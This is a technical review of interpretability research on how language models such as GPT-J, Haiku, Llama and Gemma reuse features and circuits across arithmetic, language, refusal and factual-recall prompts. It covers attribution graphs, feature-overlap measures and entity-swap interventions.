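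To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by an average of 7.21, close to the 8.34 they got by inserting the model's actual activations. Inserting a standard statistical summary of the activations raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than the summary on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

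They also traced where the addition happens. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs build the new helix. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

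GPT-J's neurons can add contributions from the two numbers but can't multiply them directly, for the same reason that a feature can't detect a sum of 5 in one step. Many neurons would have to work together to approximate the products in this formula, and each one might well look like a heuristic on its own.

Ameisen and colleagues take a position closer to that of Nikankin and colleagues, but describe the method as a "graph of heuristics". Rules about the inputs feed lookup features, which feed rules about the sum, so the rules aren't just an unordered collection whose contributions the model adds up. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the very last layers. Ameisen and colleagues see their last-digit and size paths as broadly consistent with the circles, since a period of 10 captures the last digit and a longer period captures rough size.

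The agreement isn't complete. Some important features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and circles don't describe these features well. Another promotes "simple" numbers, including small numbers, multiples of 100 and 360. But Ameisen and colleagues accept that CLT features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation, and that some of their less important features may be artefacts of a circular representation.

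The disagreement affects how much of the model's method counts as generic. If the model rotates, nearly all of its method is common to every sum, and the lookup features may be narrow slices of one smooth operation, produced by the CLT. If it uses a table, the slices are real parts of the model. A direct test would be to disable "_6 + _9" and measure accuracy on all 10,000 sums. If the model uses a table, accuracy should fall mostly on the 200 sums with those endings. If the feature is a slice of a rotation, disabling it might also affect nearby sums, such as those with endings of 6 and 8. The smeared answer for 36 + 59 can't distinguish these possibilities, because it comes from a single sum.

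### Days, months, stories and code

Newer work has tested whether arithmetic mechanisms also work for other kinds of problem. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. A group of neurons in layer 18 does the addition, and the same neurons also add plain numbers and work out days of the week.

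Goodfire reports that the neurons divide into clusters by circle, with some handling the remainder after division by 2, others by 5, and so on. An individual neuron fires in a very similar pattern in all four tasks shown. This supports the idea of rotation and is strong evidence of reuse, since a question about months has nothing obvious in common with one about numbers. The conversions into and out of this shared computation must be more specific, because 14 means February for months but Sunday for days if one counts from Monday.

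Moving the module's output around the circles changed the month the model named, so the module affects the answer. But Goodfire had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and calls its account incomplete for that reason. An effect produced at that size doesn't show how much the model relies on the module in normal use.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used the method of Nikankin and colleagues to find heuristic neurons in three Llama-3 models, for calculations written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The overlap between the sets for the three formats was greatest when they kept the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer, and it fell as they added more. The most important neurons are therefore more widely shared across formats than the less important ones. The shared neurons also tended to follow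 the same type of rule in each format.

Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in the shared neurons, not from the model using a different circuit for each format.

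The repair may have worked simply by carrying the right answer into the failed run. The researchers copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and in Llama-3-8B the answer is already readable from the last token at around that point. Such a repair would show that all three formats use the neurons' output in the same way, but the model could still have separate mechanisms for setting up the calculation.

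According to Naganna and colleagues, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) found a small set of attention connections that brings the numbers to the last token in direct arithmetic but fails on word problems and code. Models probably use a shared core for adding and more specialised steps for finding the numbers. This resembles what Anthropic's researchers found for journal references.

None of this shows whether the models add using heuristics or rotations. A neuron that responds to the last digit could count as a heuristic about remainders in one study and as part of a circle with a period of 10 in the other. Both descriptions may be incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be one method among several, and that models that split numbers into separate digits must need additional steps.

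### How text examples mislead

Ameisen and colleagues also used the complete plots to check labels they had based on passages of text, a check that is rarely possible. They found many mistakes, including the one mentioned earlier, where they had labeled a "_6 + _9" feature as detecting any sum ending in 5.

The next number tends to end in 5 whether the lookup feature or the sum feature fires. Telling them apart requires cases such as 7 + 8, where the sum ends in 5 but the lookup feature doesn't fire. A list of passages in which the lookup feature fires can't include these cases. The difference is obvious on the full grid, where the lookup feature fires on 200 pairs of numbers and the sum feature would fire on 1,000.

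Ameisen and colleagues also confused approximate-size features of different precision. Labelling errors could bias a count of generic features upward, as when a lookup feature is mistaken for a sum feature, or downward, as when a sample with too little variety makes a broad feature look narrow.

There is no equivalent grid for "Texas", "preeclampsia" or "rabbit", so similar errors in those graphs would be much harder to notice. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for features that represent many slightly different reasons for refusing a request. They also suspect that broad labels in graphs of ordinary language, such as "harmful request", combine features that do different jobs at different depths of the model, like the "add", "lookup" and "sum" features here.

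## Comparing the same features across many prompts

Two-digit addition has only 10,000 cases, but nobody can list every sentence in which the next word should be "during", or every request that a model should refuse. For such cases, researchers can choose a sample of prompts that seem to need the same step and check whether the same features appear each time. The result depends on how similar the prompts are, what counts as appearing, and how many features unrelated prompts would share.

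### Twelve prompts for one word

Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that fired on all twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. Each feature may represent a different kind of context that leads to the word; one might fire before the name of a war, for example, and another before a medical procedure.

A label such as "say 'during'" describes what a feature promotes but leaves out much of what makes it fire. Features labeled "say a capital" also differ in when they fire, so two diagrams that both contain a "say a capital" box don't show that the model reuses any feature. Researchers would have to compare the features inside the boxes, or move them from one prompt to the other and see whether they still work.

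The "during" test is strict, though. A feature with an even chance of firing on each prompt would fire on all twelve only once in 4,096 ($2^{12}$) tries. Most people would call a feature generic if it contributed to half of the contexts in which the model says "during", but such a feature would almost certainly fail the test. It would be more informative to report how many prompts each feature covered than to report that none covered all of them.

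### The opposite of "small"

The prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in three languages gave much more overlap. A feature has to be active to be in a graph, so the two counts by Lindsey and colleagues divide their 27 multilingual features into three sets:

| Set | Features | Firing test | Graph test |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all three pruned graphs | 10 | Pass | Pass |
| Active on all three prompts, but missing from at least one pruned graph | 10 | Pass | Fail |
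| Inactive on at least one prompt | 7 | Fail | Fail |

The whole difference between the firing test's 74% and the graph test's 37% comes from the ten features in the middle row, which fire in every language but have too little influence on at least one of the answers to survive pruning.

Part of the reason may be that Haiku treats English as its default output, as Lindsey and colleagues describe it. The multilingual features for saying "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. A feature can therefore have the same meaning in all three languages and still matter more in one graph than in another.

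Both percentages cover only groups of features that the researchers had already judged to be multilingual. They leave out language-specific features, such as those for an opening quotation mark in French, so neither describes a whole graph. The comparison also lacks an unrelated prompt, which would show how many of the 27 features fire on any question about words.

The percentages also depend on the number of prompts. Suppose every feature has the same independent chance of passing on each prompt. If 74% of features pass on all three prompts, that chance is 90%, and if 37% do, it is 72%. With twelve prompts, only 30% and 2% would pass on all of them. The 74% is therefore not directly comparable with the zero from the "during" test.

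Interventions provide better evidence that the languages share a mechanism. Besides the swap from antonyms to synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language each time. They also changed the language of the answer, without changing the question, by replacing the features that detect the language. The synonym swap began to work only at an unnaturally high strength, about four times the features' normal activation, but this threshold was similar in all three languages.

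### Whole paragraphs in translation

To find out whether this holds beyond short prompts, Lindsey and colleagues ran Haiku on paragraphs about a wide range of topics and on their French and Chinese translations. For each paragraph, they recorded every feature that fired anywhere in the text. They then compared each pair of languages at each layer, using the intersection over union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

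Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on the two versions. If each version activates 100 features and they have 60 in common, the union has 140 features and $J$ is 60/140, or 43%, although 60% of each set is shared. $J$ gives lower numbers than a simple share, which matters when comparing studies.

The baseline was the feature overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Any two long texts will activate some of the same features, such as those for commas and dates, so only the overlap above this baseline suggests a shared representation of the content. The overlap between translations was greatest in the middle layers. Features near the beginning and end of the model were much more specific to one language.

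Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. Larger models may therefore use more generic features, at least across languages, although the result could partly reflect how well each dictionary captures its model. This large-scale test only checks whether features fire, so it doesn't show which of the shared features affect what the model writes next.

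Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, approached the same question feature by feature. They trained small models on various mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and trained CLTs on equal amounts of each. For a feature $f$, let $p_l(f)$ be the share of its active text sequences that are in language $l$. The feature's multilingual score is

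$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

A feature that fires equally often in all five languages scores 1, and a feature that fires in only one scores 0. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A feature that fires equally often in English and French but never in the other three scores 0.43. One that fires 80% of the time in English and 5% in each of the others scores 0.48, although it looks more like an English feature.

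In their twelve-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The pattern was similar whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text, and it also appeared in a model trained without English, so the shared features don't depend on English being dominant. A four-layer model didn't show the pattern, perhaps because it was too shallow. Harrasse and colleagues also made attribution graphs. The middle layers again had multilingual clusters, but the circuits for predicting determiners (words such as "the") were still largely language-specific.

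Their score measures how evenly a feature fires across languages, not whether it fires on the same content. A feature for full stops could score close to 1 without representing any shared meaning. Lindsey and colleagues' comparison with unrelated paragraphs addresses this problem better. The two studies still agree about the layers, despite using different models and measures.

### Refusals and familiar names

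Languages are a fairly easy test of reuse, because a translation keeps the content the same. Requests that a model should refuse can differ much more in content. Lindsey and colleagues made attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts from a public dataset and ranked the features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential on the prompts that Haiku refused and were strongly connected to one another.

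The virtual weights, adjusted for how often features fire together, suggest how these features can play a role in so many prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, feed broader features that fire on many kinds of harmful requests, mostly in conversations between a user and the assistant. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features, so Lindsey and colleagues suspect that Haiku first learned about separate kinds of harm and that later training connected them.

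This is good evidence of reuse across subjects, but only within one behaviour. Haiku's refusals typically begin with the words "I apologize", so features that promote an apology would recur whatever the reason for refusing. The paper also reports no comparison with harmless requests. Haiku has features that fire in almost any conversation and push it towards declining to answer, and some of the recurring features might be among them.

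Another set of features is active in prompts about different subjects. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, "known answer" features suppress the features that would make Haiku decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the same "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them enough, Haiku declined.

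The researchers also asked Haiku about publications by Josh Batson, a member of their team who is less well known than Jordan. Haiku declined to answer, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt was active. When the researchers activated those features, Haiku invented a paper. The features therefore have the same effect in questions about sport and about publications. This is causal evidence that the model reuses them, although it comes from only a handful of prompts.

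### Attention heads shared by two tasks

Researchers compared circuits across tasks before CLTs existed, usually with attention heads as the unit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) responds to the criticism that each circuit explains only the task it was found in. It compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In one, the model reads that Anna and Tom are at a party and that Tom gives a ring to someone, and has to name the recipient, "Anna". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them.

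Researchers found the important heads by replacing a head's activations with those from a different prompt and measuring how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The tasks differ in how the model selects the word to copy. In the name task, "inhibition" heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, whereas in the colour task other heads direct them towards the object in the question.

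The two circuits contained 32 heads between them and shared 25, or 78%. Of the other seven, four were only in the name task's circuit and three only in the colour task's. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from GPT2-Medium's 384 heads, would share about two. Merullo and colleagues also point to a circuit that another team had found in a smaller GPT-2 model, for judging whether one number is greater than another. It shares essentially no heads with that model's circuit for the name task.

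They then tested whether the shared circuit works as a unit. GPT2-Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, so they didn't favour the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the copying heads responded to the inhibition signal as they would in that task.

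Merullo and colleagues chose these two tasks because they expected them to need similar steps, so the 78% figure is weak evidence about unrelated tasks. In its 2026 review of such studies, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* concludes that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting. It also cites Nainani and colleagues (2024), who found that the model reuses the original circuit on variants of the name prompt but adds connections to it.

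Later studies have measured overlap more widely. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that, on average, 73% of the heads it associates with a task are the same across two styles of prompt. Similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, share many heads, but unrelated tasks often use different ones.

The threshold for including a head can also change the measured overlap. *K-MSHC* (2025) found an overlap of about 20% between the heads that Gemma-9B uses for grammar and for arithmetic when weaker heads were included, but the overlap fell steeply at stricter thresholds. By contrast, when Naganna and colleagues compared formats of the same calculation, the most important neurons were the most widely shared. A possible explanation is that unrelated tasks share mostly components that play a supporting role, while different versions of one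 task share the components central to it.

### Six tasks and three kinds of unit

High overlap between two tasks could mean that the model uses the same procedure for both, or only that every task needs certain parts of the model. To tell these apart, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared six tasks in five open models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

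For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer and kept the top 10%. They then defined a task's circuit as the parts that appeared for at least half of its examples. They disabled each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. As a control, they did the same with a random set of parts of the same size and composition.

When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a typical example shared 89% of its circuit with the circuit for its task. But circuits for different tasks also had an average intersection over union of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share 72% of their parts, whereas two circuits each made of a random tenth of the model would share about 10%. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit.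 The circuits mattered for most tasks, since disabling them usually did more damage than disabling the random control, but they weren't specific to a task.

Individual neurons gave almost the opposite result. A typical example shared only 4% of its neurons with the circuit for its task, and circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions. Disabling a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29 percentage points more than disabling another task's neurons did.

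Li and Subramani also tested features in Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features at each layer. The table compares the three kinds of unit in that model. The last column shows how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers disable its own circuit rather than another task's, as a share of the task's normal accuracy.

| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra loss of accuracy |
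|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9% on average | 29.7% |
| Features | 17% on average | 28.3% |

A study of attention heads could therefore find mostly generic machinery where a study of features finds mostly bespoke machinery, even in the same model. The share for features also varied a lot between tasks. It was 41% for addition, 29% for the colour questions and 22% for the name task, but only 2% to 5% for the other three. Addition's top position is perhaps unsurprising, since a feature for a final digit can help with many sums, while two science questions may have little content in common.

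A feature can recur across many prompts without selecting the model's answer. In the name task, disabling the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left the model's accuracy at 100%. Disabling each example's own most important features instead made the right name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the prompt's template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

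These results may not apply to attribution graphs, because the study didn't test CLT features. Its scoring method also compares each prompt with an altered version, and a feature that is equally active on both gets a score of zero. For addition, the altered version is another sum in the same format. A feature that only indicates that the prompt is a maths problem would therefore tend to be excluded, although it could have a lot of influence in an attribution graph.

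A circuit's components can depend more on the method used to find it than on the task. Li and Subramani estimated the importance of heads and MLP blocks in two ways. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an intersection over union of only 0.23, well below the 0.56 between circuits that the first method found for different tasks.

### When overlap understates reuse

Lindsey and colleagues measure only a lower bound on generalisation, because different features can have the same function. Suppose a model has one feature that promotes the word "during" before a war and another that promotes it before an operation. A prompt about a war and a prompt about an operation would share neither feature. But the two features have the same effect and might receive input from the same earlier steps, so a count of shared features would miss most of what the prompts have in common.

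Counting groups instead of features would give an overlap of 100%, which could be too high. The choice between the two counts depends on whether the features are interchangeable. Researchers could test this by suppressing the "war" feature and activating the "operation" feature in its place. If the model still predicted "during" and the rest of the computation did not change, researchers could reasonably treat the two features as parts of one mechanism. The synonym features taken from an English prompt passed a similar test in French and Chinese.

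Tests that compare the same features across many prompts are rare. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features by hand makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises, because different features in a group may be active on each prompt.

The lower-bound argument also assumes that recurring features do the same thing each time, which isn't always true of larger units. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes which facts a shared head responds to from how its output affects later parts of the model, and both can change with the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* similarly notes that one head often produces different outputs for different tasks. A CLT feature has fixed decoder vectors, so it always writes in the same directions, but its effect on later features can still change. In the name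 task, a recurring feature may not affect the answer. Researchers can therefore treat an overlap figure as a lower bound on shared mechanisms only after checking what the shared features do.

### When overlap overstates reuse

Some parts of a model appear in nearly every circuit. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for formal tasks, such as grammar, with circuits for functional tasks, such as reasoning, and found that every circuit included all of the model's MLPs. Li and Subramani found 17 components common to all six of their tasks in Llama-3.2-3B: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mainly to the beginning-of-text marker, which is the same for every prompt.

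Generic features can greatly increase the measured overlap between two graphs. Suppose two graphs have 100 features each, and both include the same 40 features that respond to punctuation, sentence structure and other things common to most text. Of their remaining 60 features, they share only 6. The graphs then share 46 of 154 distinct features, an overlap of 30%. Without the 40 generic features, they share 6 of 114, or 5%.

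Both numbers are correct. The 30% includes all the features the two prompts share, while the 5% leaves out those that almost any prompt would need. To separate the two, researchers need a baseline of unrelated prompts, like the unrelated paragraphs in the translation experiment. The test on three prompts about "small" has no such baseline, and neither does the list of features that recur in refusals.

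The baseline should also match the format of the answers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* gives the example of two tasks that both require a yes or a no. Heads shared by those tasks might combine evidence in the same way, or they might only help produce the word "yes". Two questions about capitals raise the same problem, because "say a capital" features could recur even if the model found the two places in entirely different ways.

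Removing the parts of circuits that all tasks share doesn't necessarily change which tasks look most alike. When *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* excluded this shared network, each circuit shrank to half its size or less, but the pairs of tasks with the most overlap stayed the same. Ranking task pairs by overlap may therefore be more reliable than relying on any single percentage.

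## Sorting features by role and swapping entities

Probe prompting is an automatic way to find out what each feature in an attribution graph does, which a list of recurring features doesn't show. It measures how the graph's features respond to a few related prompts and sorts them by their responses. Birardi (2025) introduced the method in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* but did not test it with interventions. In June 2026, Birardi and Paulo published a revision with thousands of entity swaps, in which they suppressed the features for one entity, such as a state or a book, and strengthened the features for another. Both versions study Gemma-2-2B with a CLT.

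### Four roles

The program first keeps the features with the most influence in the graph. A language model then suggests concepts that matter for the prompt, such as Texas or capitals, and writes four or five probe prompts that keep the sentence structure but change the content. The program runs every feature on every probe and records which token activates it most. It also records whether that token is a content word, such as "Texas", or a function word, such as "is" or "of". Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles:

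| Role | Behaviour on the probes | Main conditions in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token detector | Peaks on one particular word | Same peak word on at least 80% of probes |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | Layer 3 or earlier, or a good match to content words |
| Relationship | Active across much of the sentence | Median sparsity below 0.45 |
| "Say X" | Peaks on function words that come before X | At least half of peaks on function words, and layer 7 or later |

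Sparsity here is the feature's peak activation minus its mean activation, divided by the peak. A feature with an activation of 10 on one token in ten and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, so its sparsity is 0.9. A feature with the same peak and a mean of 7 has a sparsity of 0.3, which is low enough for the feature to count as a relationship.

Judging a feature from a single prompt can be misleading. For example, one feature in layer 20 is most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probes, it fires on both "is" and "the", most strongly just before the word "capital", so the program classifies it as "say capital". This name is based on where the feature peaks, not the tokens it promotes, so it may not be the same kind of feature as Haiku's "say a capital" features, some of which promote the names of capitals.

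The naming rules have known faults. They shorten "New York" to "New", and the program found no valid groups when Birardi used English probes on a French prompt.

A feature's name can make it look narrower than it is, which is a more serious problem for counting generic features. Of the 29 features that the Dallas and Oakland graphs share under different names, four are called "Texas" in one graph and "California" in the other, and three are called "Dallas" in one and "Oakland" in the other. A feature that is active for both states isn't specific to Texas, and "US state" might be a better name for it.

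The role assignments seem fairly robust to small changes in the thresholds. Birardi and Paulo moved each of the four main thresholds by 10%, and at most 1.5% of about 8,000 features changed role. But they set the thresholds by hand, and their tests don't show what larger changes or different rules would do. Three automatic methods for finding clusters in the same measurements preferred 8, 10 and 13 groups, not four. The single-token detectors in particular seem to contain two different populations. Birardi and Paulo don't report how many features have each role, so their results don't show how a typical graph divides among the roles.

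### How much of the graph the groups cover

Birardi and Paulo compared the program's grouping of the Dallas graph with the hand-made one, using two scores:

| Grouping | Features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Completeness is still the influence-weighted share of the nodes' inputs that the graph explains, but here the explained inputs are those from grouped features or the prompt's tokens. Replacement is the share of the tokens' influence on the output that passes only through grouped features. Both scores count features outside the groups as error.

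Suppose (with invented numbers) that the output gets 80% of its input from a "Texas" feature and 20% from error, and that "Texas" gets 60% of its input from the token "Dallas" and 40% from error. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Completeness averages the two nodes, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for "Texas":

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.71$$

Replacement is lower because it multiplies the losses along each path, and it tends to fall as paths get longer.

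The program scores higher on both measures, but it uses about 22 times as many features. The scores also don't measure whether the groups make sense. They hardly changed when Birardi grouped the same features in three different ways. The first version did find that features in the program's groups peak on the same tokens more consistently than features in groups made by two simpler methods. That comparison is partly circular, because the program uses those peaks to form its groups.

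### What stays when the entity changes

The first version compared 39 features from the Dallas prompt with the Oakland prompt, and 25 of them (64%) transferred. The average layer, out of 26, was 6.3 for the features that transferred and 16.4 for the 14 that didn't. Birardi took this as evidence for a shared backbone in the early layers and specialised features in the later ones.

The transferred features had exactly the same activation pattern on both prompts, but the match is less impressive because features on the words before the city's name were certain to transfer, since the model processes text from left to right. Many of them are also in early layers.

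The same comparison shows why a feature's role doesn't determine its reuse. Features with the same role can behave quite differently when the city changes:

| Role | Active for both cities | Active for one city |
|---|---|---|
| Detector or concept | "capital", "containing" | "Dallas", "Texas" |
| Relationship | "(capital) related" | "(Texas) related" |
| "Say X" | "say capital" | "say Austin" |

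A role describes how a feature fires on a handful of probes about one subject, not how many other tasks it contributes to.

Birardi and Paulo later compared graphs within four domains: capitals of the states that contain given cities, books, well-known products and their founders, and painters' first names. The table gives averages over pairs of entities. "Scaffold" features are those that appear in both graphs under the same name.

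| Domain | Overlap (intersection over union) | Influence of scaffold | Influence of scaffold in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.47 | 53% | 16% |
| Products | 0.36 | 42% | 10% |
| Paintings | 0.29 | 36% | 9% |
| Books | 0.31 | 25% | 4% |

The overlap figure for US states seems to measure what two different states have in common, because it covers 1,225 pairs, the number of ways to choose two states out of 50. Birardi and Paulo present the overlap as a test of whether features stay the same when the question is worded differently, using five wordings for each entity. But the overlap figures don't show how far the features for one state depend on the wording.

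The 53% for US states is also hard to reconcile with the figure of about 50% for Dallas and Oakland, which are supposed to be an unusually similar pair. Birardi and Paulo may have calculated the two figures differently. Either way, the estimate of "about half" is uncertain, even for this one task.

The result for books may be due more to the naming rules than to the model. Two graphs about books share slightly more features than two graphs about paintings, but the scaffold for books has much less influence. A feature shared by two book graphs has unrelated names in the two graphs 40% of the time, compared with 7% for US states. Birardi and Paulo suspect that their program handles literary names badly, in which case the true scaffold for books is larger than measured.

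The fall in the late layers occurs in all four domains, as one would expect when each prompt has a different answer.

### Thousands of swaps

Lindsey and colleagues tested only a handful of entity swaps in Haiku, such as replacing Texas with California. Birardi and Paulo tried every ordered pair of entities in each domain, which for 50 states means 50 × 49 = 2,450 swaps. They set the features for the original entity to −2 times their normal activation and multiplied those for the new entity by 20, then checked whether the model gave the answer for the new entity.

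The features come in three sets, which for the states are the city, the state and the capital. The researchers tried all seven combinations of the sets, searched for a better strength if the standard one failed, and counted the best result for each pair.

The experiment had two main controls. The random control used the same number of features from the same layers, but from outside the named groups. It used three draws for each pair and the same search for a better strength. The influence-matched control took the most influential features in each graph until their total influence equalled that of the features in the real swap.

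| Domain | Pairs | All three sets, standard strength | Best combination and strength | Random control | Influence-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The influence-matched control for paintings covers only 56 pairs, on which the real swaps succeeded 16.1% of the time. With so few pairs, the difference between the real swaps and the control could easily be due to chance.

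Some of the other numbers are not quite consistent. In the comparison with the influence-matched control, the success rate for products is 50.0% instead of 41.7%. The published counts for that comparison match a total of 90 pairs, not 132, which would explain the difference. For US states, Birardi and Paulo report that single random draws succeeded 4.6% of the time at the standard strength. The best of three draws can't do worse than the average draw, so the 0.7% must come from a different calculation or a stricter rule. But even if each random success had been for a different pair, the successes would cover only 14% of the pairs, far below 72.8%.

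The choice of combination matters much more. For books, it accounts for nearly all of the success, since using all three sets at the standard strength worked for only 6.7% of pairs. The influence-matched control always used all its features at once, so it had fewer chances to succeed, and some of its features may have interfered with one another.

A smaller experiment shows how large this effect can be. Birardi and Paulo kept Austin as the new answer and tried to produce it from each of the other 49 states:

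| Features used for Dallas | States from which the swap worked |
|---|---|
| Program's groups | 40 of 49 |
| Groups made by hand | 38 of 49 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 |
| 21 most influential features | 3 of 49 |
| Hand-picked features with shuffled names | 0 of 49 |

In an earlier run, the 21 most influential features kept the program's names, so the researchers could try different combinations of them. The success rate was then 63% instead of 6%. Most of those features were evidently useful, but only in the right combination.

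The control with shuffled names is the best evidence that the groups are meaningful. It used the same hand-picked features, the same seven combinations and the same search over strengths, but it never worked, so extra attempts alone don't explain the results. The hand-made groups did almost as well as the program's groups while strengthening an average of 4 features at a time instead of about 97. This supports the hand-made groups more strongly than their low completeness score would suggest.

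### What a successful swap shows

The original swap in Haiku changed only the intermediate place, so the model still had to get from California to Sacramento. Some of Birardi and Paulo's combinations also strengthen features for the answer. If a swap strengthens "say Sacramento" and the model outputs "Sacramento", the result confirms the feature's label but doesn't test the step from state to capital. The overall success rates mix both kinds of swap, so they don't estimate how often a general two-step mechanism works.

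The rule for counting a success is also lenient. An output counts if it contains any word of at least three letters from the answer, apart from a few excluded words such as "city". An output that named only the state of Oklahoma would therefore seem to count as "Oklahoma City". The same rule applies to the controls, so it affects the absolute success rates more than the comparison with the controls.

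Many successes are also not clean swaps. In a clean swap, the new answer's logit rises and the old answer's falls, so that the new one overtakes the old. With the best combination, this happened at the first new token for 34.9% of the US pairs. Four fifths of those pairs were successes, so clean successes make up only about 28% of the US pairs. In many other cases, both answers became less likely but the new one fell by less.

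Removing the old answer is much easier than producing the new one. For US states, the standard swap removed the old answer 93% of the time, but using random features also removed it 83% of the time. At these strengths, the old answer's disappearance is poor evidence that the suppressed features were specific to it.

When Birardi and Paulo tried to change Vermont to Kansas, the model wrote that the capital was Hutchinson, which is in Kansas but is not its capital. They suggest that the "Kansas" group represents the state's cities in general, not specifically Topeka. Other swaps failed because the intervention was too strong. Changing Indiana to Arkansas produced a nonsense token at a strength of 20 but "Little Rock" at a strength of 5.

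Influence was a poor guide to which features decide the answer. In swaps with Facebook as the new product, the researchers strengthened the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features and never got the right answer at any strength, and only the full set of 67 worked. Across the domains, the successful sets also contained more features than the influence-matched sets but had the same total influence, so their features were less influential on average.

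Any count weighted by influence gives the most weight to features that many prompts share, but the features that select "Zuckerberg" or "Austin" may each have little influence. The same may be true of Hanna and Ameisen's planned-word features in Qwen. A graph could therefore be mostly generic by influence even if the model's answer depends on bespoke features.

All of these results come from one model and one kind of task, recalling a fact about a named entity. The answer is always a short name, and the three sets of features follow naturally from the question. Addition and medical diagnosis have no such obvious parts to swap. The results for paintings suggest that the method can work poorly even for factual recall. The answers to the painting questions are first names such as "Claude", which have many other associations, and 17% of the nodes in those graphs are error nodes.

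### Grouping by description and by effect

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping by giving a language model five passages on which each feature fires and the tokens the feature promotes. The language model describes each feature and then groups the descriptions. To test the groups, a language model had to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to a given group. It succeeded 67% of the time for groups made by people and 81% for automatic groups of a similar size. The paper also found the intermediate place in nearly all of its 100 questions about capitals.

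When the program grouped every feature it could, the score rose to 93%. But the nine wrong options always came from ungrouped features. As a program groups more features, the remaining ones are probably less relevant to the prompt, which would make the test easier.

The instructions given to the language model also affect how generic a graph looks. They are to avoid groups for punctuation and common function words, which are among the features most likely to recur everywhere, and they allow merging concepts whose differences don't matter for the prompt. For the Dallas question, several neighbouring states might become one group while Texas keeps its own. In a question about Georgia, the same "Texas" features could fall in the merged group. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. A program that can't distinguish a lookup feature from a feature for the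 sum would miss the difference between the narrowest part of the arithmetic circuit and one of its more general parts.

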